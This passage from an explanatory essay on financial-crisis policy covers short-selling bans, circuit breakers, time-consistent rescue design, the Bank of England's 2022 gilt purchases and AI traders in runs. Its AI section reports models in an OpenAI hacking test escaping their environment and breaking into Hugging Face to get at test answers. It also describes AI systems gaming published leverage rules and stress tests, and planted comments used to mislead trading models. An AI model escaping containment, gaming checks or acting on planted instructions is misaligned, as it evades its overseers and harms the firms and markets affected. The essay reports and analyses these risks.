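| | Weak bank | Strong bank |
|---|---|---|
| True value of assets | $100 billion | $100 billion |
| Short-term debt | $90 billion | $80 billion |
| True value of shares | $10 billion | $20 billion |
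| Market value after the 30% fall | $7 billion | $14 billion |
| Most that lenders will now lend | $84 billion | $168 billion |
| Assets the bank must sell | $8 billion, for $6 billion | None |
| True value of shares afterwards | $8 billion | $20 billion |
| Value at which short sellers sold, on average | $8.5 billion | $17 billion |

The attack on the weak bank is profitable because the forced sale destroys $2 billion, which lets the short sellers buy back at $8 billion the shares they sold at $8.5 billion. If they had pushed the market value down to $5 billion, the bank would have had to sell $40 billion of assets for $30 billion, leaving its shareholders with nothing. The same attack on the strong bank loses money because nothing forces that bank to sell assets and its shares are still worth $20 billion.

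A ban can therefore save a sound bank that is close to its lenders' limit and can raise cash only by selling assets at a loss. If the assets were worth only $92 billion, the short sellers would be right and a ban would only delay the news. No ban would be needed if the central bank lent the bank $6 billion against its assets. The model is a better argument for a short emergency ban while officials arrange such a loan than for a ban that lasts months.

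Beber and colleagues studied the short-selling bans of 2008 and those that several euro-area countries imposed in 2011. The estimated probability of default rose more at financial institutions under a ban than at others, and the increase was larger at the more vulnerable ones. This contradicts the model, which implies that bans should help the weakest banks most. The results held when they compared institutions of similar size and risk, and when they used regulators' behaviour in 2008 to predict which of them would impose a ban in 2011.

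Neither method fully rules out that regulators protected the banks they knew to be in trouble. Countries that were quick to ban short selling in 2008 may still have had weaker banks three years later. The estimates of default risk also depend partly on how much a bank's share price moves, so a ban that made prices more volatile could have raised the estimates without making the bank less safe.

Beber and colleagues suggest that bans may weaken the discipline that sceptical investors impose on bank managers. This effect seems too slow to explain a change within weeks. Investors may instead have read the ban as a sign that the regulator knew something bad, much as traders can take a rise in interest rates as a sign of a weak currency.

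By contrast, Óscar Arce and Sergio Mayordomo found in *The Impact of the 2011 Short‐Sale Ban on Financial Stability* (2016) that Spain's 2011 ban reduced its banks' risk of insolvency. The ban also left non-financial companies more exposed to short sales, so some of the pressure may have moved to companies it didn't cover. Spain's banks were under severe strain at the time, as the model requires, but one country's experience cannot outweigh the results from two crises and many countries.

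### Europe in 2020 and South Korea from 2023

Regulators have kept using bans despite this record. When the pandemic reached Europe in March 2020, Italy's regulator noted that reported short positions in Italian shares had risen by 22% in six days. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) supported a ban, arguing that short selling could worsen the downward spiral. But according to Alderighi and Gurrola-Perez, the positions had risen only from 1.19% to 1.46% of the market's value, a small amount of selling to blame for such a steep fall.

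France, Spain and several other countries also introduced bans, and most of the European bans began on 17 or 18 March. On 18 March the European Central Bank announced €750 billion of bond purchases. It is therefore hard to separate the bans' effect on the recovery that followed from that of the bond purchases. The same problem arose in September 2008, when a ban coincided with a rescue.

South Korea banned short selling from November 2023 to March 2025, after its regulator found that foreign banks had been selling shares they had not borrowed. The regulator wanted time to build a system to detect such sales. The main share index rose by 5.7% on the first day of the ban and fell by 2.3% on the second. When short selling resumed on 31 March 2025, the index fell by 3%, but investors around the world were selling shares that day because they expected new American tariffs. It closed slightly below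 where it had closed on the first day of the ban, almost 17 months earlier, and rose to record highs later in 2025. The ban was therefore not enough to keep prices up, and prices could rise sharply without it. But a political crisis and a boom in demand for memory chips also moved Korean shares in these years, so the ban's effect cannot be determined from the index alone.

### How a trading halt can hasten the sales it should stop

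Traders who expect to lose the chance to sell have a reason to sell early. If the market has a circuit breaker, a rule that halts trading when prices fall by a set amount, they can see how close a halt is.

Suppose that the market will close for the day if the index falls by 7%, and that it is already down 5%. An investor has to raise cash by the evening. If she waits and the market stays open, she expects to get a price 0.5% better. If it closes first, she has to borrow the money at short notice, which costs her 4%. She should sell now if the probability of a closure, p, satisfies

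p × 4% > (1 − p) × 0.5%,

which means any probability above 11%. Her sale pushes the index closer to the limit, which gives the next investor a stronger reason to sell. Selling is again a strategic complement, as it was for the traders who could break a peg only together. Economists call the pull of the limit on prices the magnet effect.

At the start of 2016, China introduced a rule that stopped stock trading for 15 minutes if an index of 300 large companies fell 5%, and for the rest of the day if it fell 7%. The index reached both limits on 4 January, the first day of trading under the rule. It did so again on 7 January, when the market closed within half an hour of opening. On both days, the index reached the second limit within minutes of trading resuming. The regulator suspended the rule on the evening of 7 January, after four trading days.

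The speed of the falls after each pause fits the magnet effect, but investors had other reasons to sell. The Chinese currency was weakening, and a six-month ban on sales by large shareholders was about to expire, so other investors may have wanted to sell before those shareholders could. Chinese shares also kept falling that month after the rule was suspended.

Hui Chen, Anton Petukhov, Jiang Wang and Hao Xing show in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* that a magnet effect does not require panic. In their model, optimistic investors borrow from pessimistic ones to buy shares. While the market is open, the optimists can limit their losses by selling as prices fall. Once it closes they cannot, and a large enough fall in the shares' value would leave them unable to repay. They therefore have to sell shares and pay off their loans before the closure, and the pessimists will buy only at a price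 they consider low enough. As prices approach the limit that triggers a closure, this makes them lower and more volatile, and more likely to reach the limit than if there were no rule.

The effect is stronger when the pessimists own a small share of the wealth. Prices then mostly reflect the optimists' views while the market is open, so they have further to fall when the pessimists' views take over. A market can therefore be most exposed to a rush to sell when nearly everybody in it is confident. The model leaves out some of the benefits of a pause, such as time to check a rumour or to raise cash for a lender who demands it.

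American experience is more favourable to halts. Trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7%, stops for another 15 if it falls 13%, and ends for the day if it falls 20%. The index reached the first limit on four days in March 2020 but never the second. A working group of exchanges and trading firms concluded that the halts had calmed the market. But its members had helped to design and run the rule, and nobody knows what prices would have done without it. On two of the four days, the index closed well below the level at which trading had stopped.

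The gap between the limits may explain the difference between the two countries. After the first pause, investors would be unable to sell until the next day if the market fell a further two percentage points in China, or a further 13 in the United States. An investor who needs cash by the evening has little reason to rush to sell if the worst she is likely to face is another 15-minute wait.

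## Fixed rules or discretion in crisis support

Investors knew the limit that would trigger China's trading halts in 2016, so they could sell before the market reached it. An authority that decides each case as it arises avoids this problem, but firms will plan around what they expect it to decide. The St. Louis Fed's *Rules vs. Discretion* explains that a rule can prescribe different responses to different circumstances, provided that officials choose them in advance.

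### Why experience under one policy misleads planners of the next

Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that economists cannot predict the effects of a new policy from how people behaved under the old one, because people take the policy into account when they decide what to do. Economists call this the Lucas critique.

Suppose that pension funds have to sell £12 billion of bonds in a typical crisis, and the central bank announces that it will buy that amount next time. For every £1 billion of purchases they expect, the funds keep £0.6 billion less in cash and have to sell that much more in the next crisis. Their sales then come to £19.2 billion. If the central bank raises its plan to match, sales rise to £23.5 billion, and they continue towards

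12 / (1 − 0.6) = £30 billion.

Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, examined what happens when policymakers keep re-estimating people's behaviour and adjusting policy accordingly. In most of their examples, policy settled, but not at the best level. In some it never settled, and the attempts to stabilise the economy made it less stable. The same would happen here if the funds cut their cash by £1 billion or more for each £1 billion of expected help.

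Charles Goodhart pointed out in 1975 that a statistical relationship tends to break down once officials use it for control, an observation now known as Goodhart's law. For example, the gap between dealers' buying and selling prices is a useful sign of trouble in a bond market as long as no policy depends on it. If a central bank promised to buy bonds whenever the gap reached 2.5 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point), dealers with bonds to sell could widen their quotes to trigger the purchases. The central bank would then see wide gaps on calm days too, and could no longer use them to recognise a crisis.

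### Promises that officials will want to break

Kydland and Prescott were mainly concerned with promises that officials have good reason to abandon later. One of their examples is a flood plain where nobody should build. Suppose a flood is certain, it would destroy £30 million of houses, and living there is worth £5 million to the owners. If the owners believed the government would never build flood defences, they would stay away. But once the houses are there, it makes sense to spend £20 million on defences to save £30 million of property. The owners foresee this, so they build, the government pays for the defences, and the country ends up £15 million worse off.

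The promise not to build defences is time-inconsistent, meaning that the best plan today will no longer be the best choice when the time comes to carry it out. This can happen even if officials are well informed and care about the future. In Kydland and Prescott's two-period version, x₁ and x₂ are what people do in each period, X₁ and X₂ show how those actions depend on policy, π₂ is policy in the second period and S is the welfare of society. An official who chooses π₂ when the second period arrives will set

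∂S/∂π₂ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂X₂/∂π₂) = 0.

Somebody choosing the whole plan in advance would add another term to the left-hand side:

(∂X₁/∂π₂) × [∂S/∂x₁ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂X₂/∂x₁)].

Expected policy affects what people do beforehand, such as whether they build on a flood plain. An official who decides case by case ignores this effect because the houses already exist by then. Discretion and a fixed rule therefore lead to the same choice only if the effect is zero, as it is when the government faces only a passive hazard, which doesn't anticipate policy.

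Money & Banking's *Time Consistency* defines a time-consistent policy as one that a future policymaker has no opportunity or no incentive to abandon. A law against building on a flood plain removes the incentive, because there are no houses to save. *Bailouts, Time Inconsistency, and Optimal Regulation* (2013) similarly finds that limits on companies' debt can remove the government's reason to rescue them. But in the model in *Towards Time-Consistency in Bank Regulation*, a regulator would later prefer a looser limit than the one it should have set in advance, and looser limits make rescues more likely.

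### Can uncertainty replace a promise?

An authority that cannot credibly refuse help can still use constructive ambiguity. Supporters argue that firms will keep more cash if they cannot count on a rescue, while officials remain free to save a sound firm and let an insolvent one fail.

Nosal and Ordoñez (2013), in *Uncertainty as Commitment*, argue that a government's ignorance can discipline banks. The government in their model would rescue banks in a general crisis but would not rescue a single troubled bank, because a healthy rival could take that bank over at a lower cost to society. When the first bank gets into trouble, the government cannot tell which situation it is facing.

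Suppose each of two banks has a project that will pay 3, but that needs another 1 in cash if the bank gets into trouble. Each unit of public money costs society 2.5 in total, because the taxes that pay for it distort the economy. There is a 20% chance that neither bank gets into trouble, a 40% chance that one does and a 40% chance that both do. The bank with less cash shows signs of trouble first. When the government sees them, it puts the chance that the other bank is also in trouble at 0.4 / (0.2 + 0.4), or two in three. If neither bank has any cash, the gains to society are:

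| | Both banks in trouble | Only one in trouble | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rescue at once | 1.0 | −1.0 | 0.33 |
| Wait | 0.5 | 2.0 | 1.0 |

An immediate rescue loses money when only one bank is in trouble, because the help is open to every bank and the healthy one takes it too. The government therefore waits, even though it will lose the first bank if both are in trouble. Neither bank wants to be the first to fail, so each tries to hold slightly more cash than the other. When one bank holds half the cash it would need, the other gains about 0.3 on average by holding slightly more rather than the same amount. Both keep adding cash until they can survive without help, as they would if the government could commit to refusing it.

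The discipline disappears if the government becomes too pessimistic. When it thinks the chance that both banks are in trouble is above 86%, it rescues the first one at once, and neither bank holds any cash. Nosal and Ordoñez suggest that American officials let Lehman fail in 2008 partly because they did not know how far the trouble had spread. But uncertainty can also lead officials to rescue a bank. Nosal and Ordoñez cite Continental Illinois, which officials rescued in 1984 when they had little information and feared that its collapse could threaten more than 2,000 other banks.

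The argument is also weaker when one bank is very large. Its rivals may be unable to take it over, so it can expect help even if it fails first. Smaller banks then need to be only slightly safer than the large one. Contracts that spread losses among banks can have a similar effect, because they let the government infer more about the cause of a failure from its timing.

Deliberate vagueness is harder to sustain than real ignorance, because investors learn from what officials do. Suppose investors think it equally likely that an authority always rescues firms or that it tosses a coin each time. They would put the chance of a rescue at 75% at first, and at 94% after three rescues in a row. Only a refusal would restore their doubt, and refusing does the most damage in the middle of a crisis.

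Vagueness can also start a run on a sound firm. Nosal and Ordoñez cite work by Cukierman and Izhakian, who show that uncertainty about policy can cause a sudden collapse when investors act on the worst case they consider possible. Suppose lenders will stay only if they are sure that the chance of a rescue is at least 50%. They think it is between 60% and 80%, until a confusing official statement makes them think it could be between 40% and 100%. The midpoint is still 70%, but they all leave because the worst case is now below 50%. An authority that wants to stay vague should therefore be vague about the terms of its help but clear that it will stop a panic.

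### The Bank of England's gilt purchases in 2022

In September 2022 the Bank of England announced how much it might spend on government bonds (gilts) and when it would stop, but did not disclose the highest price it would pay. It was trying to stop forced sales of gilts by liability-driven investment (LDI) funds. Pension schemes use these funds to hold assets that rise and fall in value with the pensions they have promised. The funds borrow to buy gilts, so the schemes can keep some of their money in shares and other investments.

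A fund with £100 million of gilts, half of them bought with borrowed money, has £50 million of debt. If gilts fall by 30%, its gilts are worth £70 million and it has £20 million of its own money left. To bring its debt back to half of its assets, it must raise £15 million from its pension schemes or sell £30 million of gilts. Many schemes had the money, and higher interest rates had reduced the value of the pensions they owed by more than they had reduced the value of their assets. But the schemes could not move the cash quickly enough, so the funds had to sell.

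On 23 September the chancellor, Kwasi Kwarteng, announced tax cuts and energy subsidies, and the government increased its planned gilt sales for the year from £131.5 billion to £193.9 billion. Within three trading days the yield on 30-year gilts, the return investors demanded, had risen by 1.3 percentage points. On the evening of the 27th, fund managers warned that several funds would probably have to start winding up the next morning, and Bank staff worked overnight to design the purchases. Cunliffe (2022), the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, told Parliament in a letter of 5 October that the funds' warnings implied at least £50 billion of extra sales. The market for long-dated gilts normally traded about £12 billion a day.

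| Gilt purchases, 28 September to 14 October 2022 | Amount |
|---|---|
| Original ceiling, 13 auctions of up to £5 billion | £65 billion |
| Ceiling after the Bank doubled the limit for the last five auctions | £90 billion |
| Offered to the Bank in the first six auctions | £10.4 billion |
| Bought in the first six auctions | £3.7 billion |
| Bought in total | £19.3 billion |

The Bank bought much less than its ceiling partly because it refused most of the early offers. Alexander, Fakhoury and colleagues (2023), in *Financial stability buy/sell tools*, explain that it set a minimum yield, and therefore a maximum price, before each auction. If a gilt yielded 4% in the market and the Bank required an extra basis point, it rejected any offer at a yield below 4.01%. The below-market price put off traders who were only hoping for a generous buyer, but funds that badly needed cash accepted it.

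The Bank kept the required margin for ordinary gilts secret. If it had announced a margin of one basis point, every seller could have offered exactly that. But a distressed fund needs some idea of which offers the Bank will accept. The Bank published results after each auction, and later added the yield margin on the best offer it had rejected.

The Bank needed a different limit for inflation-linked gilts because their market had almost no buyers by 10 October, and small trades could move the quoted prices. When the Bank began buying these gilts the next day, it would not accept yields below those at the close on the 10th. This limit was public, but traders could not influence it because the Bank had based it on prices from before its announcement.

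Several features made the operation harder to exploit:

| Feature | What it discouraged |
|---|---|
| Secret yield margin | Offering gilts at exactly the highest price the Bank would pay |
| Limit based on earlier closing yields | Raising the quoted price just before an auction |
| No target for total purchases | Holding out for a better price because the Bank had to buy |
| Fixed end date | Putting off repairs while the Bank supported the market |

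### The end date and the resale

The Bank chose 14 October because it estimated that the funds could reduce their debts by then if they worked quickly. It also had reason to stop because it was about to start selling gilts it had bought in earlier years to stimulate the economy, and open-ended purchases could have looked like a return to that policy. *Thirteen days in October* (Hauser, 2022), a speech by the Bank's head of markets, suggests that some traders made this mistake at first, when long-term yields fell by more than a percentage point in a day. If yields had stayed that low, the funds would have had less reason to raise money before the purchases ended.

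The fixed end date risked what Hauser calls a "cliff edge". If many funds still had gilts to sell on Monday 17 October, the forced sales could resume with no large buyer, and the Bank would have a strong reason to start buying again. Funds could foresee this, and each fund that delayed made an extension more likely, which gave other funds more reason to delay. This made delay a strategic complement, like gambling in Farhi and Tirole's model.

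Some people expected the Bank to extend its intervention. Andrews wrote in The Spectator that a two-week extension had seemed likely, and Maddock-Jones reports in *Andrew Bailey warns pension funds they have 'three days' before intervention ends* that the pensions industry was asking for more time. On 11 October Andrew Bailey, the Bank's governor, told the funds that "you've got three days left now". Bloomberg's *BOE's Bailey Has a Message for Funds* (2022) reports that the pound fell below $1.10 and American shares dropped after his remarks. Yields on some gilts passed 5% the next day.

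The funds sold more after the warning, and the Bank made three-quarters of its purchases in the final week, but this is only moderate evidence that the warning worked. Cunliffe (2022) wrote in a second letter to Parliament, on 18 October, that many funds had already expected to sell most in that week, because by then they would know how much money their pension schemes could provide. Hauser (2023) argues in *Looking through a glass onion* that the hard deadline was critical in getting the schemes to act. He helped to run the operation, so his judgement is not independent, although NIESR (2024), a research institute, also says the Bank acted as a genuine market-maker of last resort.

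The Bank continued to support the market after its purchases ended, through a temporary facility that ran from 10 October to 10 November. The facility lent to banks against a wider range of corporate bonds so that they could lend to their pension clients. On the day the purchases ended, the government replaced Kwarteng and cancelled a planned corporation tax cut, and on 17 October it reversed several other measures. Yields fell back soon afterwards. Because the cause of the original sell-off was disappearing, we can't tell whether the Bank could have kept to its end date if the government had kept to its plan.

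At the time, OMFIF's *Central banks struggle to reduce bloated balance sheets* (2022) criticised the purchases for failing to stabilise yields. But the Bank wanted to stop forced sales while letting investors respond to the government's borrowing. It was not trying to hold yields at a particular level, as it had tried to hold the pound in 1992. A trader who bet on higher yields was therefore not betting against a price the Bank had promised to defend.

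The Bank sold the gilts between 29 November and 12 January. It had no fixed timetable and invited dealers to ask for the ones they wanted, at or above the midpoint between the market's buying and selling prices. It could also refuse to sell a gilt whose price had fallen sharply since the previous day, and did not say how large a fall would count. Traders therefore had little to gain from pushing a price down before a sale. Hong Kong had struggled to sell its shares without revealing its plans to traders, but the Bank's task was easier because its holding was small compared with the gilt market.

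### Lending on terms set in advance

Alexander and colleagues argue that a central bank should lend against bonds instead of buying them where it can. If a fund sells £100 million of gilts to the central bank and their price then falls by 10%, the central bank loses £10 million. If the fund borrows against the gilts, it bears the loss itself, so it has more reason to be careful beforehand. A loan also has an end date, whereas a central bank that buys bonds has to decide when to sell them.

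The central bank can protect itself by lending less than the collateral is worth. If it lends £95 against £100 of gilts, it loses money only if the borrower defaults and the gilts have fallen by more than 5%. It can also discourage routine use by charging a penalty rate, a principle that goes back to the Victorian journalist Walter Bagehot. If funds can normally borrow at 4% and the central bank charges 5%, they will use its facility when private lenders demand 8% but not in ordinary times.

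Lending would not have stopped the sales in 2022, because the LDI funds needed to reduce their debt and had too little spare collateral to borrow against. The pension schemes that invested in them had collateral, but many could not borrow at short notice.

The Bank has since tried to deal with this problem through its Contingent Non-Bank Financial Institution Repo Facility, which opened for applications on 28 January 2025. In a repo, the borrower sells a bond and agrees to buy it back later, so it works like a secured loan. Insurers, pension funds and LDI funds with large gilt holdings can apply, according to the Bank of England's *Contingent Non-Bank Financial Institution Repo Facility (CNRF)*. They must provide evidence that they are in good financial health and likely to remain so. A pension scheme that has joined could borrow against its gilts and pass the cash to its LDI fund, although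 its trustees would still have to decide quickly.

Under this arrangement, the Bank sets the rules for access in advance but keeps discretion over when to lend. It will lend only when severe disruption in the gilt market threatens financial stability. Members cannot be sure they will be able to borrow, so they have a reason to keep their own cash. However, if the Bank is slow to act, they may have to sell before it lends. Officials had a night to prepare in 2022, but a crisis among AI trading systems might not allow that much time. Hauser treats the choice between permanent facilities and discretion as an open question.

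### Why firms avoid facilities that mark them as weak

A firm may refuse cheap help if borrowing would make it look weak. Suppose an insurer can save 0.5 percentage points, or about £420,000, by borrowing £1 billion from the central bank for a month. If other lenders find out and charge it an extra 0.25 points on £10 billion of debt for a year, it loses £25 million. It should therefore borrow only if the chance of discovery is below about 2%.

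Lenders' suspicions can also be self-fulfilling. If lenders think that only weak firms use the facility, sound firms avoid it, so only weak firms use it. Penalty pricing makes this worse, because a firm that pays more than the usual market rate appears to have no better option. The central bank needs to set a price high enough to discourage routine borrowing, but low enough that using the facility doesn't suggest a firm is in trouble.

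The design of a facility can make borrowing less revealing. In 2022 anyone could sell gilts to the Bank through a dealer, so a sale did not publicly identify a fund in difficulty. Under the new facility, firms show that they are healthy before they join, and the Bank lends only when the whole market is under strain, so borrowing should reveal less about any one firm. This has not yet been tested in practice, and if lenders remain suspicious, the first firms to borrow may still attract attention.

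### Asking firms how they would react

The Lucas critique suggests that the Bank cannot predict how firms will use a new facility just by studying how they behaved without it. It could instead ask them. In its system-wide exploratory scenario, which Simmons & Simmons' *Bank of England opens Contingent NBFI Repo Facility for applications* (2025) mentions in connection with the new facility, firms reported how they would react to an imagined market shock, then considered how they would respond to one another's reactions.

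Suppose pension funds plan to borrow £10 billion from banks in a crisis, but the banks plan to lend them only £4 billion. Each plan could look reasonable in a test that examined firms separately. Combining the plans reveals a shortage of £6 billion, which the funds would have to cover by selling gilts. When the banks learn of these sales, they may expect gilt prices to fall and decide to lend even less, so a second round of the test can reveal a larger shortage.

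Firms' answers are weaker evidence than what they do with money at stake. A fund that expects a rescue has little reason to admit this to the authority that would provide it. The exercise may also change the behaviour it measures, because a fund that learns how much others plan to sell has a reason to sell first.

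## AI systems as traders in a crisis

In *Artificial intelligence and financial crises*, Danielsson and Uthemann (2025) argue that AI trading systems could make crises that used to take days or weeks unfold in minutes or hours. They treat an AI system as a rational agent that maximises the goal it is given, and adapt Morris and Shin's currency game to work out when such agents would start a run.

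### A choice between running and staying

When a shock arrives, each investor in the model either stays or runs, which means selling assets or withdrawing money. An investor who runs earns and pays nothing. One who stays pays c, such as the cost of financing a position, and earns b if no crisis comes. Let θ now be the strength of the financial system, measured as the share of investors whose exit would cause a crisis.

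Suppose that everybody who runs gets out in time. An investor whose estimate is exactly at the cut-off thinks every share of runners from 0 to 1 is equally likely, so she puts the chance of avoiding a crisis at θ*. She is indifferent when θ* × b = c, which gives

θ* = c/b.

If c/b is 0.4, the system fails at any strength below 0.4 and survives above it. A higher cost makes a crisis more likely here, because the investors who stay pay it. In the currency game the attackers paid the cost, so raising it protected the peg.

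### Better signals and shared information

Danielsson and Uthemann expect AI systems to estimate the strength of the system more accurately than people do. The size of the errors again has no effect on the threshold, so better private estimates alone do not make a crisis more or less likely. They do change how many investors run:

| Strength of the system | Share who run if estimates may be wrong by 0.1 | Share who run if estimates may be wrong by 0.01 | Crisis? |
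|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 15% | None | No |
| 0.42 | 30% | None | No |
| 0.38 | 50% | All | Yes |
| 0.35 | 65% | All | Yes |

When estimates are accurate, nobody leaves a system that is going to survive, which avoids some needless sales. But supervisors also lose the warning they get when estimates are poor and withdrawals build up as the system weakens from 0.45 to 0.42. With accurate estimates, everybody stays until just before they all leave.

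AI systems may also share more of their information, because they learn from similar data, have similar designs and read the same market feeds. As in the currency game, several outcomes become possible once public information is precise enough compared with private information. Better private estimates, the other effect of AI, make this less likely. If AI cut both errors in the earlier currency example to a third of their size, the ratio of the private error to the square of the public error would rise from 1.25 to 3.75, and several outcomes are possible above about 2.5. Equal improvements in both kinds of information can therefore make a self-fulfilling run newly possible.

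### How speed moves the threshold

Let m be the share of investors that are AI systems. They always get out in time, while a human who tries to run succeeds with probability p and otherwise ends up in the same position as someone who stayed. If everybody runs, the share who get out is (1 − m)p + m. An investor at the cut-off therefore thinks that completed exits could be anything from zero to that share, and puts the chance of avoiding a crisis at θ* divided by it. She is indifferent when

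b × θ* / [(1 − m)p + m] = c,

so

θ* = (c/b)[(1 − m)p + m].

With c/b at 0.4, the threshold depends on the share of AI traders and on how quickly humans can leave:

| Share of AI traders | Humans get out half the time (p = 0.5) | Humans get out nine times in ten (p = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.20 | 0.36 |
| Half | 0.30 | 0.38 |
| All | 0.40 | 0.40 |

AI traders make the system more fragile by withdrawing more money from it. The effect is large only where people are slow to withdraw money themselves, and in some places they are no longer slow. For example, customers of Silicon Valley Bank asked to withdraw more than $40 billion in a single day in March 2023.

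The formula also holds only if failed attempts to leave do no harm. Danielsson and Uthemann define a crisis by the share of investors who decide to run, which would make the threshold 0.4 regardless of how fast anyone was. Counting only completed exits makes more sense for a bank, which loses only the cash it pays out, than for a market, where unfilled sell orders can themselves push the price down.

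The paper says that fast traders create a motive to get out first, but in its model an investor who gets out receives the same payoff whether first or last. Real markets reward the first to leave. According to Danielsson's lecture slides *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Goldman Sachs and Deutsche Bank moved first and lost little when the investment firm Archegos collapsed in 2021. Credit Suisse lost $5.5 billion and Nomura $2.87 billion. Adding a race to the model would strengthen the argument about speed, but it would also undermine the assumption that AI traders always get out, because in a market full of them most would be racing one another.

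### Rules that firms exploit and facilities that they must believe in

Danielsson and Uthemann's advice to central banks seems contradictory. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Danielsson describes the rules for individual banks as an unusually good target for AI because they are known and rarely change. An AI system could look for "leverage that does not show up as leverage", or arrange a portfolio to pass a stress test without making it less risky. In *How central banks can meet the financial stability challenges*, Danielsson and Uthemann (2025) give the example of derivatives that have the same economic effect as borrowing but that the leverage rule treats differently. Yet they also want central banks to announce lending facilities that would open automatically when markets reach a set level of stress, which would give AI systems another published rule to study.

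Most evidence that AI systems pursue a measure instead of its purpose comes from outside finance. In July 2026, models in an OpenAI test of hacking skills escaped from their test environment and broke into the AI company Hugging Face. Danielsson writes that they did this to get the test's answers, while METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, thought they were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored. Fines and prison deter the firm that owns an AI system, and the firm can build the expected fine into the system's goal, though Danielsson argues that these penalties do not deter the system itself.

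The case for announcing a facility follows from the run model. Suppose b is 1 and c is 0.4, and that the central bank's loans would save investors who stay 0.2 of their losses in a crisis. An investor at the cut-off is now indifferent when the chance of avoiding a crisis, q, satisfies

q × 1 + (1 − q) × 0.2 = 0.4,

which gives a q of 0.25 instead of 0.4. With half the traders AI systems and p at 0.5, the threshold falls from 0.30 to 0.19, slightly below its level in a market of humans with no facility. If traders think there is only an even chance that the loans will arrive in time, the threshold falls only to 0.25. (*Artificial intelligence and financial crises* claims that automatic facilities "raise the cut-off", but in its own model a facility that prevents runs has to lower the threshold.)

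Constructive ambiguity is riskier when a run may be over before officials can meet. Danielsson and Uthemann argue that AI systems may even start a run they would otherwise have avoided if they assess the central bank as unprepared.

Firms can exploit a facility if they gain more when it opens than they lose by triggering it. Suppose it opens when a bond index falls by 5%. Some funds sell £2 billion of bonds as the price falls from 100 to 95, receiving 97.5 on average, and lose £50 million when they buy the bonds back at 100 after the facility has calmed the market. If the central bank then lends them £10 billion for a month at one percentage point below the market rate, they save about £8 million, so the scheme loses money. If it lends for a year at two points below, they save £200 million and make a profit. If the market is so thin that £200 million of sales would move the index by 5%, triggering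 the facility costs only £5 million, and even the one-month loan makes the scheme profitable.

An announced facility is therefore safe only if triggering it would cost firms more than the loans are worth to them. A penalty rate helps, as does a trigger that depends on large markets rather than firms' self-reported figures. AI makes safe design harder because it can search many triggers for the cheapest one to set off. Danielsson (2025), in *AI and financial stability*, accepts that a poorly designed facility would invite gaming but doesn't say how to tell a good design from a poor one.

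Danielsson argues for a published trigger mainly because traders will not plan together for a fall beyond the level at which the central bank steps in. They can still plan for a smaller one. If the central bank acts at 95, a trader can sell short at 100 and buy back at 95, much as traders in the yen market looked for the level at which Japan would act. But the trigger also limits buyers' losses. Someone who buys at 96 risks losing 1 and could gain 4, so if traders believe the promise, the price may recover before it reaches 95.

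Firms can also exploit the list of assets a facility accepts. If a central bank lends £95 against either of two bonds with a market price of £100, a firm will offer the bond it expects to lose more value. Danielsson and Uthemann suggest setting collateral requirements and discounts in advance. If the central bank also took in and valued the collateral before a crisis, its staff could check it at human speed, and only the cash payment would have to be automatic.

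Even with these safeguards, firms that expect to be able to borrow could still keep less cash. A minimum cash rule, which Farhi and Tirole recommend, could prevent this, but firms can use AI to look for ways around that rule too. Central banks can announce the facility and still make the cash rule harder to exploit by revising it often and checking firms' actual holdings as well as the ratios they report.

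### Do different models make different trades?

If every firm's AI system reacts to news in the same way, they will all try to sell at once and find few buyers. Danielsson calls this a monoculture, and fears that supervisors will join it by using the same few models as the firms they oversee. Nobody would then see a danger that those models miss, and supervisors might take the agreement between their model and the firms' as a sign of safety. He names one exception, the Bank of Korea, which uses a domestic model on its own platform.

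Buying models from different companies may diversify trading less than it seems. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) tested seven large language models in 64 trading scenarios. It measured how similar the models' trades were after removing the part that responded to the gap between an asset's price and its value. The more capable two models were, the more alike they traded. Models from the same company did not trade significantly more alike than models from different companies.

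If σ² is the variance of this remaining part for one model and ρ is the average correlation between models, the variance of the average across N models is

(1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ².

Only the first term shrinks as N grows. Ross and colleagues estimated σ² at 0.021 and ρσ² at 0.010. Averaging ten models would therefore reduce the variance to about 0.011, compared with 0.002 if the models were independent. The link with capability is less certain than the reported significance suggests, because the 21 pairs come from seven models, each of which appears in six pairs.

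Similar trading can sometimes help a market. In a simulated market, prices followed the asset's true value more closely as Ross and colleagues replaced random traders with language models. The result reversed when every model received eight comments per round claiming that the displayed value was 25–30% too high. With only AI traders in the market, the average pricing error rose to between five and seven times its baseline. The comments also told the models to trade on the lower estimate, so the experiment partly measured whether they follow instructions. Each condition had only three runs. Still, a speculator who had sold the asset short would want to plant such comments, and would need to deceive only a few widely used models.

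One kind of model can place most of the orders in a market where several kinds trade. In *Shared Models, Selective Trading, and Order Flow*, Li and Bandyopadhyay (2026) simulated a market with five traders each from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral model families. When they added an explanation to a bare announcement of layoffs, the Mistral traders acted on 75% of their opportunities, up from 14%. Mistral's share of orders rose from 17.5% to 57.4%, and the whole market went from 54 net sales to 55 net purchases.

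Li and Bandyopadhyay then tested six new events under a preregistered plan. Adding one favourable and one unfavourable opinion to the same facts again changed which model families traded, by about a fifth of all active decisions on average. When they repeated the test with different wording, the same families gained in only three of the six events, so it was hard to predict which model would dominate. They used small models that anyone can download, and the market was too deep for the models' orders to move prices much. The results are good evidence that counting the models in use does not measure the diversity of trading, but they are not evidence about crashes.

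### Do AI traders follow the crowd?

The best-known evidence that AI could calm markets comes from two economists at the Federal Reserve. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Hansen and Lee (2025) repeated an earlier experiment on herding, replacing its 32 finance professionals with language models. Each trader saw a private signal about an asset and the trades of earlier traders, then chose whether to buy, sell or do nothing.

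*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) reports that AI models followed their own signals 61–97% of the time, compared with 46–51% for professionals. Cascades, in which traders ignore their own signals, affected 0–9% of the models' decisions and about 20% of the professionals'.

Hansen and Lee also found that the models, when told to maximise profit, would herd in situations where herding is profitable. Lee (2026) explains in a set of slides when this happens. In one version of the experiment, traders know there is a 95% chance that earlier trades came from informed people, but the market maker, who sets the price, puts this chance at only 14%. The price therefore reacts too little to each trade.

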